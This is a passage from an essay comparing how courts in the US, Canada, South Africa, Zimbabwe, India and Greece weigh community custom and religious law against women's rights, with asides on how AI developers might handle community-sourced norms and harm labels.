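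Okin's argument is the better guide to which rules to be suspicious of, but it is weaker on who should correct them. *Lovelace* shows that the state offering to protect women may have written the rule itself.

### The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. It is not a treaty, but Canada passed an act to implement it in 2021. Three of its articles bear directly on these cases:

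- Under article 34, indigenous peoples may keep their own institutions, customs and legal systems, in accordance with international human rights standards.
- Article 44 guarantees every right in the Declaration equally to indigenous men and women.
- Article 46 allows limits on these rights only if they have a basis in law, comply with international human rights obligations, do not discriminate, and are strictly necessary to respect other people's rights or meet the most compelling needs of a democratic society.

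Article 46 sets a strict form of the limitation test, which also applies to a state that wants to restrict a nation's self-government. Article 34 could support a council that wanted to preserve a patriarchal custom, if it were read alone and its reference to human rights standards were overlooked. Article 44 makes that reading much harder to defend. The Declaration recognises a people's right to determine its own membership, but Santa Clara's women would have to enjoy that right on the same terms as its men. The residency rule in *Dickson* does not distinguish by sex, so article 44 has little bearing on it. Articles 34 and 46 would require a judgment about whether the rule meets general standards on equality and political participation.

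Martin and O'Bonsawin cited the Declaration as evidence that neither individual nor collective rights can absolutely override the other. Koshan and colleagues reply that the Declaration's main aim is self-determination, so it could equally support letting indigenous institutions balance the two. The wording allows both views, because article 34 sets a standard but doesn't say who decides whether it has been met. A nation could accept international human rights and still object to a Canadian court applying the Charter to it.

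The Vuntut Gwitchin constitution has its own equality guarantee, and the Supreme Court left Dickson free to bring a claim under it. But the nation had not yet set up a system for resolving disputes, so Canadian judges would have heard that claim too.

### A nation's government and a company's panel

The judges who deferred to indigenous nations relied on features of those nations that a panel recruited by an AI company doesn't have. Marshall sent Martinez to tribal forums, and the trial judge trusted the people of Santa Clara because they would live with the result. The Vuntut Gwitchin can vote out their councillors and amend their constitution, as they did when they changed the residency rule. Nobody elected the participants in *STELA* or the Lucknow workshop, and people who dislike their answers can't appeal to them.

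A developer that adopts a panel's rule disadvantaging women therefore cannot cite *Martinez* and *Dickson* to justify it as respect for self-government. A panel's answers could sometimes be better evidence than a council's of what people in the community think, since a company can seek out people the council leaves out, such as women who married outside the community or members who live far away.

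A nation's government has a much stronger claim, but mostly over its own affairs. A developer building a language model with a First Nation should generally let its government decide how the model uses the nation's stories and describes its institutions. The government's authority over membership does not give it the right to hide a member's legal options from her. If a woman asks whether her children can enrol, the model should state the nation's rule accurately and tell her where she can challenge it, even if the only place is the council that wrote it.

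## Customary inheritance and marriage in South Africa

Unlike the written rules of Santa Clara Pueblo and the Vuntut Gwitchin, much African customary law is unwritten, and people adapt it as their lives change. South Africa's Constitutional Court therefore has to find out what a custom is before it can decide whether the custom is compatible with human rights. It had to do this in cases about a dead man's house, a chief's successor and a husband's second marriage.

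### From the repugnancy rule to the bill of rights

Under the colonial *repugnancy rule*, judges measured African custom by their own society's idea of justice. In *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004), the Constitutional Court of South Africa quoted McLoughlin, a president of the Native Appeal Court, on a custom that kept women under male guardianship and stopped them from going to court alone. McLoughlin did not find the custom repugnant, because the settlers' law still placed similar restrictions on many wives. The rule therefore did not protect women from a kind of inequality that the colonisers also practised.

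South Africa's 1996 constitution measures custom against a bill of rights instead. Four sections, which *Custom versus Customary Law* summarises, set out the place of custom:

- Section 30 gives everyone the right to take part in the cultural life of their choice, within the limits of the bill of rights.
- Section 31 gives members of a cultural, religious or linguistic community the right to enjoy their culture together, within the same limits.
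- Section 39 requires courts to promote the "spirit, purport and objects" of the bill of rights when they develop customary law. It also preserves other rights that come from custom, if they are consistent with the bill.
- Section 211 recognises traditional leaders and requires courts to apply customary law where it is applicable, subject to the constitution and to legislation on customary law.

The Constitution still sets minimum rights that custom must respect, but an elected assembly wrote it, and it binds the settlers' mainly Roman-Dutch common law as well as African custom. During the negotiations of the early 1990s, traditional leaders wanted to exempt custom from the equality clause, and rural women's groups helped to defeat them. A court can't reject a custom just because it differs from the common law. If a custom violates a right, section 39 lets judges change it, whereas the repugnancy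 rule only let them refuse to apply it.

### Bhe and the eldest male heir

Vuyo Mgolombane, a carpenter, died in 2002 without a will. He left a plot in Khayelitsha, near Cape Town, and the temporary shelter on it where he had lived with Nontupheko Bhe, a domestic worker, and the younger of their two daughters. A magistrate named his father, who lived in the Eastern Cape, as the only heir, and the father planned to sell the plot to pay for the funeral. The court heard a second case at the same time. Charlotte Shibi's brother had died unmarried and childless, and what remained of his estate went to a male cousin instead of to her.

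Both magistrates had applied *male primogeniture*, under which the eldest son inherits, or the nearest male relative through the male line if there is no son. The Black Administration Act of 1927 imposed this rule on most Africans who died without a will. All 11 judges agreed that the relevant part of the Act was racist and invalid, and that the rule discriminated against women.

Deputy Chief Justice Pius Langa, writing for ten of the judges, accepted that the rule once had a purpose, because the heir took over the family head's duties, managed the property for everyone and supported the widow and children. But many families no longer live together, and an heir can now take the property without accepting the duties, while most dependants are too poor to sue him.

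The judges disagreed about what should replace the rule. Langa considered developing it, but thought the court would first have to know what people's custom now was, and the parties had brought too little evidence. Leaving later courts to work it out case by case would be slow, and magistrates would probably go on using the old rule. The majority therefore applied the Intestate Succession Act, the general law for people who die without a will, until parliament could pass something better. They adapted it for men with several wives:

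child's share = value of the estate ÷ (number of children + number of surviving spouses)

Each widow receives a child's share or a fixed minimum sum, whichever is larger. If the estate is too small to give every widow the minimum, the widows divide it equally. Relatives may agree on a different division, but officials must check that stronger family members have not exploited weaker ones.

Justice Sandile Ngcobo, the only dissenter on this point, thought the court did not need the missing evidence. He reasoned that a court has to know what people do when it develops a custom to keep up with practice, but when it develops one to comply with the bill of rights, it only has to compare the rule with the right. He would have removed the word "male", so that an eldest daughter could succeed. Families would have agreed on whether to follow custom or the general law, and a magistrate would have settled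 disputes according to what was fair, with particular regard to young children and other dependants.

Ngcobo pointed out that people may keep following a rule after a court has struck it down. He also thought the Intestate Succession Act suited nuclear families better than extended ones. Suppose both parents die and leave a house to several children, and two of the older ones demand their shares in cash. If the others can't buy them out, the family has to sell the house, and nobody has a duty to shelter the youngest. Under custom, the successor would have to keep a home for them.

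That is a weakness in the majority's solution, but Ngcobo's would have left a widow dependent on her husband's eldest child. Ngcobo noted that neither case concerned widows' rights, but Langa's rule gave widows their own share of the estate. For a widow whose stepson wants her out of the house, a share is worth more than his duty to support her.

Neither judgment rests on good evidence of what families did in practice. The parties and magistrates had taken the custom from textbooks and earlier cases, and Ngcobo doubted that people lived by this version. The court had invited the National House of Traditional Leaders to comment but received no reply.

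### Inheritance in practice after Bhe

The two Bhe daughters inherited in equal shares, and the court ordered their grandfather to sign the property over. Parliament put much of the majority's approach into a statute in 2009. It is much harder to tell whether families who never go to court behave differently.

The legal scholar van Niekerk argued that abolishing primogeniture would be "a theoretical exercise" and would widen the gap between official law and what people do. *Reflection on Bhe v Magistrate Khayelitsha* (Himonga, 2017) compares Ngcobo's judgment with later field research on custom and finds major areas of agreement. This agreement gives van Niekerk some support because it suggests that many families still treat a home as something to look after together rather than an asset to divide.

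Practice had begun to change before the 2004 *Bhe* judgment. A law reform report cited in *Bhe* found that widows often took over their husbands' land, especially if they had young children, and that some families passed property to the youngest son. Aninka Claassens and Sindiso Mnisi reported in 2009 that rural women had been winning land from traditional leaders by appealing to both custom and equality. Even if more daughters inherit now than in 2004, *Bhe* may not be the reason. To find out, a researcher would have to compare estates from before and after the judgment, including those that families settle without telling an official.

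### Zimbabwe's opposite answer in Magaya

Zimbabwe's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Magaya v Magaya* in 1999. Venia Magaya was her father's eldest child, and a local court first named her his heir. Her younger half-brother challenged this, and five judges unanimously gave him the estate because he was a man.

Zimbabwe's constitution at the time exempted customary law from its ban on discrimination. According to Ngcobo in *Bhe*, the Zimbabwean judges held that the ban did not cover sex discrimination, and that the exemption would have protected the custom even if it had. South Africa's traditional leaders had wanted a similar exemption.

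The exemption does not fully explain the result, because the same court had allowed an eldest daughter to inherit in 1987. It had reasoned that, because a statute made everyone an adult at 18, custom could no longer exclude women as permanent minors. The judges in *Magaya* overruled that decision. Parliament had already changed the inheritance rules, but only for people who died from November 1997 onwards, and Magaya's father had died earlier. Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution now voids customs that infringe women's constitutional rights.

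### A royal family that changed its own custom

In *Bhe*, the Constitutional Court expressly left open whether women could be excluded from becoming chiefs. The Valoyi, a Tsonga-speaking community in Limpopo province, had already dealt with the question themselves. Chief Fofoza Nwamitwa died in the 1960s without a son, and his brother Richard succeeded him. The Equal Rights Trust's *South African Constitutional Court Protects Customary Law's Development towards Gender Equality* (2008) reports that the royal family met in December 1996 and unanimously chose Fofoza's daughter, Phillia Shilubana, as the next chief. They wanted to bring their custom into line with the new constitution.

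Richard died in 2001, and his eldest son, Sidwell, claimed the position. He won twice in the lower courts. In *Nwamitwa Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2006), the Supreme Court of Appeal asked whether choosing Shilubana had followed the tribe's customs and traditions. She was almost certain to lose on that test because the Valoyi had never had a female chief.

In 2008 the Constitutional Court unanimously ruled for Shilubana. Its judgment in *Shilubana v Nwamitwa*, which Corruption Watch's *Shilubana v Nwamitwa* (2022) summarises, sets out what a court should consider when people disagree about a custom:

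- the community's past practice
- its right to develop its own law, which section 211 protects
- the need for flexibility, weighed against legal certainty and rights that people already hold
- the effect of a change on constitutional rights
- how the community made the change
- how vulnerable the people affected by it are

Past practice alone can't decide the matter, because then no community could ever adopt a new rule. The Valoyi authorities had the power to change their law and had used it to promote equality. Sidwell had expected to hold the position he lost, but that did not give him a right to it.

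*Succession of women to traditional leadership* (2008) criticises the judge for insisting that there was a customary "law", rather than a rule, that the community had to amend before a woman could succeed. If succession was always open to negotiation, the royal family may have needed no special power to choose her. The judge's reading assumes that the content of a custom can be fixed at a particular date, which helps a court but may not reflect how the Valoyi thought about it.

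The royal family and its councils were also the most powerful people in the community, and this time they used their power in a woman's favour. The listed factors would give much less support to a royal family that resolved to take widows' houses, since the fourth and sixth would both count against it. The court did not order any other community to accept female chiefs.

### Nine witnesses on a first wife's consent

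Modjadji Mayelane married Hlengani Moyana under Tsonga custom in 1984. After he died in 2009, she learned that another woman, Ngwenyama, claimed to have married him in 2008. Mayelane argued that the second marriage was void because Tsonga custom required her consent and nobody had asked for it. *MM v MN and Another* (2013), the Constitutional Court of South Africa's judgment in the case, records that both lower courts had decided it without examining the custom.

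The Constitutional Court asked for evidence and received affidavits from nine people. Three were in polygynous marriages (one husband with several wives), and the others were traditional leaders, officials and academics. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen (2014), in *Sailing Between Scylla and Charybdis*, count four who thought the first wife had to consent, four who did not and one who was uncertain.

| Witness | Position | Account of the custom |
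|---|---|---|
| Bungeni | Chief in a polygynous marriage | Consent is necessary |
| Rikhotso | Woman in a polygynous marriage | Consent is necessary |
| Shirinda | Man in a polygynous marriage | Consent is necessary, but elders put pressure on a wife who refuses without good reason |
| Sithole | Acting headman | The wife is expected to agree; if she refuses unreasonably, her husband may marry anyway or divorce her |
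| Maluleke | Headman | Consent is unnecessary |
| Mayimele | Adviser to traditional leaders | The husband decides |
| Shilubane | Member of a commission on leadership disputes | She must be told, but her husband can go ahead if his relatives support him |
| Boonzaaier | Anthropologist | The marriage is valid without telling her or getting her consent |
| Mhlaba | Legal academic | The effect on validity is uncertain; the families try to settle the matter |

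Even this count overstates the support for requiring consent. Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen include Sithole among the four who required it, although he would have let a determined husband go ahead without it.

In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another* (2013), all ten judges of the Constitutional Court of South Africa ruled in Mayelane's favour, but they disagreed about what Tsonga custom was. Six found that it required a husband to inform his first wife before marrying again, so Moyana's second marriage was invalid because he had not told Mayelane. They then developed the custom so that future marriages would also need the first wife's consent. Three others thought the custom already required consent and needed no development. Justice Raymond Zondo reached a similar view from the evidence Mayelane had given at the start.

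Kruuse and Sloth-Nielsen argue that the affidavits do not support the majority's finding. They also think the court failed to ask whether telling the first wife was a legal duty or only good manners. The validity of the second marriage depended on the answer. Headman Maluleke wrote that a husband tells his wife so that "she should not be surprised" when another woman arrives, which sounds more like courtesy. Tamanaha had already pointed out that law is difficult to separate from etiquette.

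Their suggestion that the court should have given more weight to traditional leaders and experts is less convincing. Most of those witnesses doubted that the husband had to inform his wife. Rikhotso, the only woman among the three witnesses who lived in polygynous marriages, said that he needed her consent. If expertise means holding an office in the community, the experts on a custom will often be men who benefit from it.

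The ruling also harmed Ngwenyama. A second wife loses her marriage if her husband didn't ask for his first wife's consent, even though she can't make him ask and may not know that he has a first wife. The Women's Legal Centre Trust warned the court about this. In a 2022 High Court case, a husband tried to use this protection for first wives in a dispute with a later wife, arguing that their marriage was void because his first wife had never consented. The judge noted that he had offered no evidence of such a rule in Pedi custom.

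Dafel (2013) points out in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another* that no party had asked the court to develop the custom and that the judges heard no argument on doing so. The judges did try to publicise the change by ordering that copies of the judgment and a summary go to the House of Traditional Leaders and the home affairs minister, the Mail & Guardian reported.

The consent rule has since spread beyond the Tsonga. GroundUp's *Court annuls man's second marriage because his first wife did not consent* describes a ruling on marriages that followed Bapedi and Swati rites. According to familylaws.co.za's *The Factual Matrix*, the judge saw no need to examine each group's custom again. That approach is reasonable if the rule comes from every wife's right to dignity and equality, but the ruling is not evidence that Bapedi or Swati communities have always required consent.

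### Written custom and stored harm labels

In *Bhe*, Ngcobo distinguished three forms of customary law: the living law that people actually follow, the official version in statutes and judgments, and the version that academics teach. A court can recognise a custom without further proof if the custom's content is easy to establish. Otherwise it can hear experts or consult textbooks and earlier cases, but it needs to treat the written sources with caution.

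A written version of custom stays the same when practice changes, and it depends on whose account the writer recorded. Langa quoted the legal scholar Thandabantu Nhlapo, who explained that colonial law treated the male head of the household as the only owner of property and ignored wives' strong rights to use land. In precolonial custom, everyone under the head counted as a minor, including his unmarried sons, but officials turned this into a rule about women. The Conversation's *Why South African community's win against mining company matters* adds that writing down custom gave colonial chiefs more power over land and people.

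Courts can also freeze a custom when they try to update it. Rautenbach (2019) argues that a judgment on customary law binds later courts until legislation or another judgment changes it. But people can return to court and show that their practice has since changed.

Harm labels carry the same risks, often with no equivalent of that second hearing. Suppose a developer had asked Valoyi elders in 1995 which stories about their community were offensive, and they had objected to one about a female chief. A model trained on that label would have kept classifying the story as offensive after the royal family chose Shilubana as chief. To fix this, the developer would have had to train the model further as well as correct the dataset. Other companies might also have copied the old label.

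A developer could reduce this problem by recording when it collected each label, who gave it and whether the norm would put that person at a disadvantage. It should also separate the community's norms from its own corrections, as the *Mayelane* majority did. The majority's finding that Tsonga husbands must tell their first wives about a further marriage was a claim about custom, which new evidence could disprove. The requirement that they also obtain consent was the court's own change, based on constitutional rights. If a developer stores its corrections as the community's norms, nobody can later tell which entries need fresh evidence and which need a better argument.

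Some norms are better kept in a document that the model consults when it answers, because the developer can amend it without retraining the model. The *Shilubana* factors would help the developer decide when to amend it. A resolution that women in the community helped make would deserve more weight than one that a few officials announced on their behalf.

Even a developer that collects no labels has to deal with outdated accounts of custom, because language models learn from textbooks, statutes and old judgments. If a South African widow asks who inherits her husband's house, a model could easily describe male primogeniture as her people's custom. It should tell her that the courts no longer enforce that rule against her and that she has a share of her own. It should also tell her that she can refuse if her husband's relatives propose a different division.

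## Religious law and women's rights in India and Greece

A South African court can develop a custom because people made it and keep changing it. Judges have less freedom to change religious law, since believers trace it to scripture or the will of a god. State courts in India and Greece have nevertheless applied religious law to marriage and inheritance, and women have asked those courts to let them rely on the general law instead.

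### Personal law in India

*Personal law* is family and inheritance law that depends on a person's religion or community. In India it dates from 1772, when British administrators in Bengal decided that courts should judge Hindus by Hindu law and Muslims by the Quran in family matters. Since independence, parliament has replaced much of Hindu law with statutes that also cover Sikhs, Buddhists and Jains, but has left most Muslim family law uncodified. A 1937 act requires courts to apply sharia, or Islamic law, instead of local custom to Muslims' marriages, divorces and inheritances, but does not list the rules. India's system is weak legal pluralism in Griffiths's sense because the state decides whose law applies to whom.

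India's constitution supports both sides of the argument. Article 25 protects each person's freedom to practise a religion, subject to public order, morality, health and the other fundamental rights. Article 26 lets religious denominations manage their own religious affairs. But article 44 directs the state to work towards a uniform civil code, a single family law for everyone. In 1951 the Bombay High Court ruled that personal law need not comply with fundamental rights. *Triple Talaq and Women's Rights in the Indian Supreme Court*, from the Oxford Human Rights Hub, gives this ruling as the reason judicial review of personal law is so controversial.

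Couples can avoid some of this by having a civil marriage under the Special Marriage Act of 1954, as Quimbee's *Mohammed Ahmed Khan v. Shah Bano Begum* explains, but both partners have to choose it. A woman who married under Muslim law cannot move her marriage to the civil system by herself if it goes wrong.

### Shah Bano and the Quran

Mohammed Ahmed Khan, a lawyer, married Shah Bano in 1932, and they had five children. In 1975 he drove her out of their home. In April 1978 she asked a magistrate in Indore for 500 rupees a month under section 125 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which lets a magistrate order a man with sufficient means to support a wife who cannot support herself. Khan then divorced her and said he owed her nothing more. According to the standard textbooks, a Muslim husband had to support a former wife only during *iddat*, a waiting period of about three months. Khan had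 also deposited 3,000 rupees as *mahr*, a sum a husband promises his wife at marriage. The magistrate awarded her 25 rupees a month. The High Court raised this to 179.20, although she put his income at about 60,000 rupees a year.

Khan appealed to the Supreme Court of India and lost. Chief Justice Y.V. Chandrachud wrote for all five judges in *Mohd. Ahmed Khan vs. Shah Bano Begum and Ors* (1985). He began with the statute, Section 125, which counts a divorced woman who has not remarried as a wife and makes no exception for Muslims. Its purpose is to prevent destitution, so the spouses' religion is irrelevant, and the section overrides personal law if the two conflict.

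Chandrachud then argued that they did not conflict, because the textbook rule covered only women who could support themselves. He quoted several English translations of verses 241 and 242 of the Quran's second chapter, which describe maintenance or "provision" for divorced women as a duty on the righteous. The All India Muslim Personal Law Board, an organisation that defends Muslim family law, replied that the verse addressed the especially pious, not Muslims in general. The judges called this a "shuffling plea". They also rejected Khan's argument that mahr had discharged his duty, writing that a man may promise his wife money as a mark of respect but does not divorce her for that reason.

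Shah Bano would have won even if the judges had not interpreted the Quran, because they had already decided that section 125 took precedence over Muslim personal law. By interpreting it, five judges who were not Muslims told Muslim organisations that they had misread their own holy book. Chandrachud opened the judgment with a quotation about the degradation of women in Islam, although he set it beside an equally harsh line from the Hindu lawgiver Manu. He ended by regretting that India still had no common civil code.

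The judges turned to the Quran because it let them present the result as consistent with Islam, and some Muslims agreed. Danial Latifi, a Muslim lawyer, argued Shah Bano's case, and a social worker named Begum Temur Jehan intervened on her side. But a minister had told parliament in 1973 that the government would wait for Muslim opinion to form before changing Muslim law, much as India later promised in its declaration on CEDAW. Chandrachud thought such a wait would be endless, since "no community is likely to bell the cat".

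### The 1986 Act and Danial Latifi

After large protests, parliament passed the Muslim Women (Protection of Rights on Divorce) Act in 1986, apparently to undo the judgment. The Act seemed to end a husband's duty to support his former wife after iddat. If she still could not support herself, a magistrate could order the relatives who would inherit from her to pay, in proportion to their shares. If they could not, the magistrate could order payment from the state's wakf board, which oversees Muslim charitable endowments. A lawyer for the National Commission for Women later called this remedy illusory, because the boards were short of money and a destitute woman's heirs are often too young or too old to help.

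Latifi challenged the Act. The Supreme Court of India upheld it in *Danial Latifi & Anr. vs. Union of India* (2001), but interpreted it in a way that gave Muslim women back most of what they had lost. Under the Act, a husband owed his former wife fair "provision and maintenance", which had to be "made and paid to her within the iddat period". The government argued that this phrase limited how long the support lasted, but the judges read it as a deadline, which gave the husband about three months to arrange support for the rest of his former wife's life, or until she remarried. They also treated "provision" and "maintenance" as separate duties, since one had to be "made" and the other "paid".

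This is an ingenious reading of the Act, because the judges themselves noted that its purpose appeared to be to free husbands from paying after iddat. They adopted it because courts prefer to interpret a statute in a way that keeps it valid, and the government's version would probably have been unconstitutional. It would have denied Muslim women, because of their religion, a remedy that every other divorced woman had.

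The Personal Law Board's lawyer complained that the judges in *Shah Bano* had interpreted religious rules written in a language they did not know. The new bench started from the 1985 judgment and "not the original texts", without defending or reconsidering the earlier interpretation. This avoided another dispute about the Quran, but it made one bench's reading the official account of Islamic law, much as Dutch officials had made Pospisil's book the official account of Kapauku custom.

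Section 5 of the Act also let a divorced couple choose section 125 instead, but only if both of them declared in writing that they preferred it. The Commission's lawyer said this made the woman's remedy depend on the "whim, caprice, choice and option" of her husband. A man who wanted to pay less had no reason to agree. In *Mohd. Abdul Samad v. State of Telangana* (2024), two judges of the Supreme Court held that a divorced Muslim woman may use section 125, the 1986 Act or both, whatever her former husband prefers.

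### Shayara Bano and instant divorce

In 2015 Shayara Bano's husband ended their marriage with a letter that said "talaq", the Arabic word for divorce, three times. *Shayara Bano versus Union of India and Others* (Herklotz, 2017) explains that this method let a Muslim man divorce his wife immediately and without involving the state. Shia Muslims do not recognise it. The Hanafi school, which most Indian Sunnis follow, considers it sinful but valid.

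In *Shayara Bano v. Union of India and Others* (2017), the Supreme Court of India voted three to two to set aside instant triple talaq, which let a Muslim man divorce his wife immediately by saying "talaq" three times. The three judges in the majority did not all give the same reason.

| Judges | Instant divorce in Islam | Instant divorce under the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Nariman and Lalit | Permitted at best, and sinful even to the Hanafi school | The 1937 Act enforces it, so it must satisfy the right to equality, and it fails |
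| Joseph | Contrary to the Quran, so not part of sharia | No ruling on whether uncodified personal law must comply |
| Khehar and Nazeer | Sinful, but valid and integral to the faith of Hanafi Sunnis | Religious freedom protects it, so only parliament can end it |

Justice Rohinton Nariman, writing also for Justice Uday Lalit, struck down instant divorce on constitutional grounds. He held that the rule was "manifestly arbitrary" and breached article 14, the guarantee of equality, because it let a man end a marriage on a whim, without any attempt at reconciliation. The old Bombay ruling had exempted personal law from fundamental rights, but Nariman treated instant divorce as part of the 1937 Act, and legislation has to comply with those rights.

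Justice Kurian Joseph relied on the Quran, writing that "what is bad in theology is bad in law as well." He reasoned that the Quran requires an attempt at reconciliation before a divorce becomes final, and that instant divorce leaves no time for one. The 1937 Act made sharia the law for Muslims, so a practice that contradicts the Quran had no legal force.

Chief Justice Jagdish Khehar and Justice Abdul Nazeer, in dissent, accepted that everyone in the case thought instant triple talaq sinful. But they held that it was part of the faith of Hanafi Sunnis because, by their account, Hanafis had followed it for more than 1,400 years. SabrangIndia's *SC declares instant triple talaq "unconstitutional"* quotes their view that a court should not decide whether religious practices are "prudent or progressive or regressive". They would have barred husbands from using the practice for six months while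 parliament considered a law.

Oxford Law Blogs (2018) therefore describe the split as 2:1:2. The split matters for later cases because only two of the five judges held that the constitution forbade the practice. NewsClick's *The Supreme Court's Triple Talaq Judgment* notes that Joseph took no position on whether uncodified personal law is subject to the constitution. He also agreed with the dissenters that the 1937 Act had not turned the rules of divorce into statute law, so a majority rejected the step on which Nariman's argument depended.

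Joseph's route is attractive to anyone who wants believers to accept the result, because they would be following their religion more closely instead of giving part of it up. Many Muslim women wanted this change. In a 2015 survey of 4,710 Muslim women by the Bharatiya Muslim Mahila Andolan, a Muslim women's organisation that campaigned against instant divorce, about 92 per cent wanted to end oral, one-sided divorce. A campaign group's survey may overstate support, but probably not by enough to reverse that result.

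A religion's own teachings may not support an argument for women's rights. The Quran gives a son twice a daughter's share of an inheritance, and the wording leaves judges much less room for interpretation than the verses on divorce do. Women who object to that rule have to rely on the constitution. According to Hindustan Times' *Muslim inheritance challenge may hinge on Sabarimala verdict* (2026), petitioners have brought a constitutional challenge, arguing that the rules discriminate against Muslim women by giving them smaller shares.

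In 2019, Parliament went further than any of the judges had and made pronouncing instant divorce a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Many people who had welcomed the judgment opposed the law. A husband in prison can hardly pay maintenance, and a wife may hesitate to report him if he could go to jail.

### The essential religious practices test

Under the *essential religious practices test*, Indian courts apply the protection of articles 25 and 26 to a practice only if it is an essential part of the religion. The Supreme Court introduced the idea in 1954, in a case about a Hindu monastery, and said that judges should look to the religion's own doctrines. In later cases it relied more on its own view of what a religion needs. By 2004 it was asking whether the character of the religion would change if the practice disappeared.

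The 2004 case concerned the Ananda Marga, a Hindu sect whose members wanted to perform a dance in public with knives and human skulls. The founder had made the dance a religious duty in 1966. The court held that it was not essential because the sect had already existed without it since 1955. By that reasoning, a religion cannot acquire an essential practice after its early years. South Africa's Constitutional Court avoided a similar mistake when it let the Valoyi choose a female chief.

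Nariman applied the 2004 version in *Shayara Bano*. Muslim jurists sort actions into five degrees, from commanded to forbidden. He placed instant divorce at best in the third degree, which covers religiously neutral acts, and more probably in the fourth, which covers acts condemned as unworthy. He reasoned that Islam would remain the same religion without instant divorce, so article 25 did not protect the practice.

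Critics object that the test requires judges to decide theological questions. Judges have no religious training, believers did not choose them, and they can rule that something a devout person regards as a duty is optional. *Shayara Bano* is good evidence for this objection. All five judges heard the same arguments and agreed that the Hanafi school considered the practice both sinful and valid. Two concluded that it was integral to the faith, and three that it was not.

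A court can't avoid religious questions altogether, because it has to know what a religion involves to protect it. The test's defenders can also argue that it helped reform, for example by letting judges open temples to Dalits without declaring Hinduism itself unjust. But a practice can be essential to a religion and still injure people, and a harmless practice can deserve protection even if it is minor.

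A developer unintentionally applies the same test by asking an expert whether a norm reported by a participant is "really" part of Islam or Hinduism before deciding whether the model should follow it. The expert may belong to one school and the user to another. The developer does not have to decide which school understands Islam correctly for the model to explain that Hanafi jurists treated instant divorce as valid, that Shias did not, and that Indian law no longer recognises it.

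### Women at Sabarimala

The Sabarimala temple in Kerala is dedicated to Ayyappa, a god devotees regard as eternally celibate. Pilgrims traditionally prepare with 41 days of abstinence. By custom the temple did not admit women aged 10 to 50, roughly the years when women menstruate, and a 1965 state rule gave such customs legal backing. In September 2018 the Supreme Court voted four to one to strike down the rule and end the exclusion (Mohanty 2026, *Sabarimala case*).

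Chief Justice Dipak Misra and Justice A.M. Khanwilkar relied on the essential practices test and thought Hinduism would not change if women of all ages could enter the temple. They also held that Ayyappa's devotees were ordinary Hindus, not a separate denomination, and so could not claim the right under article 26 to manage their own affairs. Agrawal (2020) accepts that precedent may have justified the finding on denomination, but objects that the majority then seemed to presume that only separate denominations have group rights over a place of worship. The criticism has some force because article 26 also mentions "any section" of a denomination. LegalFly's *Indian Young Lawyers Association v. State of Kerala* notes that Nariman, the third judge in the majority, relied on women's own freedom to worship and on the ban on sex discrimination.

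Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, whose father had written *Shah Bano*, added a ground that nobody else on the bench adopted. Most lawyers had taken article 17, the ban on untouchability, to concern caste. He argued that the Constituent Assembly had deliberately left the word undefined. It had rejected an amendment that would have tied the word to religion or caste, and one member had remarked in the debates that people also treated women as untouchable at certain times. He reasoned that untouchability is wrong because it shuts people out for being considered polluting, and that excluding women because they menstruate rests on the same idea.

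Much depends on whether the temple excluded women because it considered them unclean. The exclusion's defenders said instead that it protected the god's celibacy and the pilgrims' 41-day vow. But they also said that menstruating women could not complete the 41 days, which again relies on an idea of purity. Chandrachud objected to the celibacy argument too, because it made women bear the burden of men's self-control. If Article 17 applies, temple officials who kept women out might have been committing a crime, because the article binds private people as well as the state and has no exception for religion.

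Justice Indu Malhotra, the bench's only woman, dissented. Her main points were these:

- None of the petitioners was a devotee of Ayyappa. If outsiders could challenge any religious practice, minority religions would be especially exposed.
- A religious community should decide which of its practices are essential. Courts should step in only against a social evil such as *sati*, the burning of widows.
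- Judges cannot measure religious belief by reason, and a diverse country has to allow people practices that others find illogical.
- Ayyappa's devotees had a strong claim to be a denomination, with their own vow and rituals.
- Article 17 concerns caste. The temple did not treat women as a class as polluting, since it admitted girls and older women, and other Ayyappa temples admitted women of every age.

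Malhotra was right that the petitioners' distance from the temple was a problem. After the judgment, many women devotees said they would wait until they were 50 to enter. But she treats the community as if its members agreed, and a woman who worships Ayyappa and wants to enter at 30 is less likely than an association of lawyers to bring a case against her own temple. Malhotra's exception for social evils also means that judges still have to decide which practices are oppressive. That is a question about harm, though, and judges have more experience with harm than with doctrine.

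Chandrachud discussed an alternative called the *anti-exclusion principle*, which the lawyer Gautam Bhatia has developed. Under it, a court accepts a religion's own account of its doctrines but does not protect a practice that excludes people in a way that damages their dignity or their access to basic goods. Judges would still disagree about Sabarimala, where the loss is entry to one important temple. They would have to defend their view of how serious that loss is, but they could let devotees interpret what the deity Ayyappa wants.

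The judgment was difficult to enforce. Crowds blocked women on the route to the temple, and IACL-AIDC Blog's *10 Cases that Shaped India in 2018* reports that only two had entered after four months and that the court received more than 50 petitions to reconsider.

### The nine-judge reference

In November 2019, the court neither confirmed nor withdrew its decision. It framed seven wider questions about religious freedom for a larger bench, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court likely to pronounce verdict in Sabarimala reference case by December*. The questions include how articles 25 and 26 relate to the right to equality, how far judges may examine whether a practice is essential, and whether people outside a religious group can challenge its customs.

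Nine judges under Chief Justice Surya Kant heard arguments for 16 days and reserved judgment on 14 May 2026. In August, *Supreme Court To Hear Bodh Gaya Temple Act Challenge After Sabarimala Reference* (Jain, 2026) reported that a decision might come by 6 October, but none came. On 25 November, Justice B.V. Nagarathna, one of the nine, indicated that the court would probably rule before it closes for Christmas on 18 December. As of 5 December 2026, it has not ruled.

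Several other disputes depend on the answer. Mohanty describes one, which the court has put off until January, about the Knanaya Catholics, a community in Kerala that allegedly expels members who marry outside it. The challenge to Muslim women's inheritance shares may also have to wait. If the nine judges abandon the essential practices test, lawyers in all these cases will have to argue about the harm a practice does. If they adopt Malhotra's view, a challenger may first have to show that she belongs to the group. A model that answers questions about Indian religious law will need an update soon after the ruling, whichever way it goes.

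### A Muslim widow and a civil will in Greece

For most of the twentieth century, Greece applied Islamic law to the Muslim minority of Western Thrace, near the Turkish border. It traced the arrangement to treaties of 1920 and 1923 that protected the minority's customs. State-appointed muftis, who are Islamic legal authorities, decided marriage, divorce and inheritance cases.

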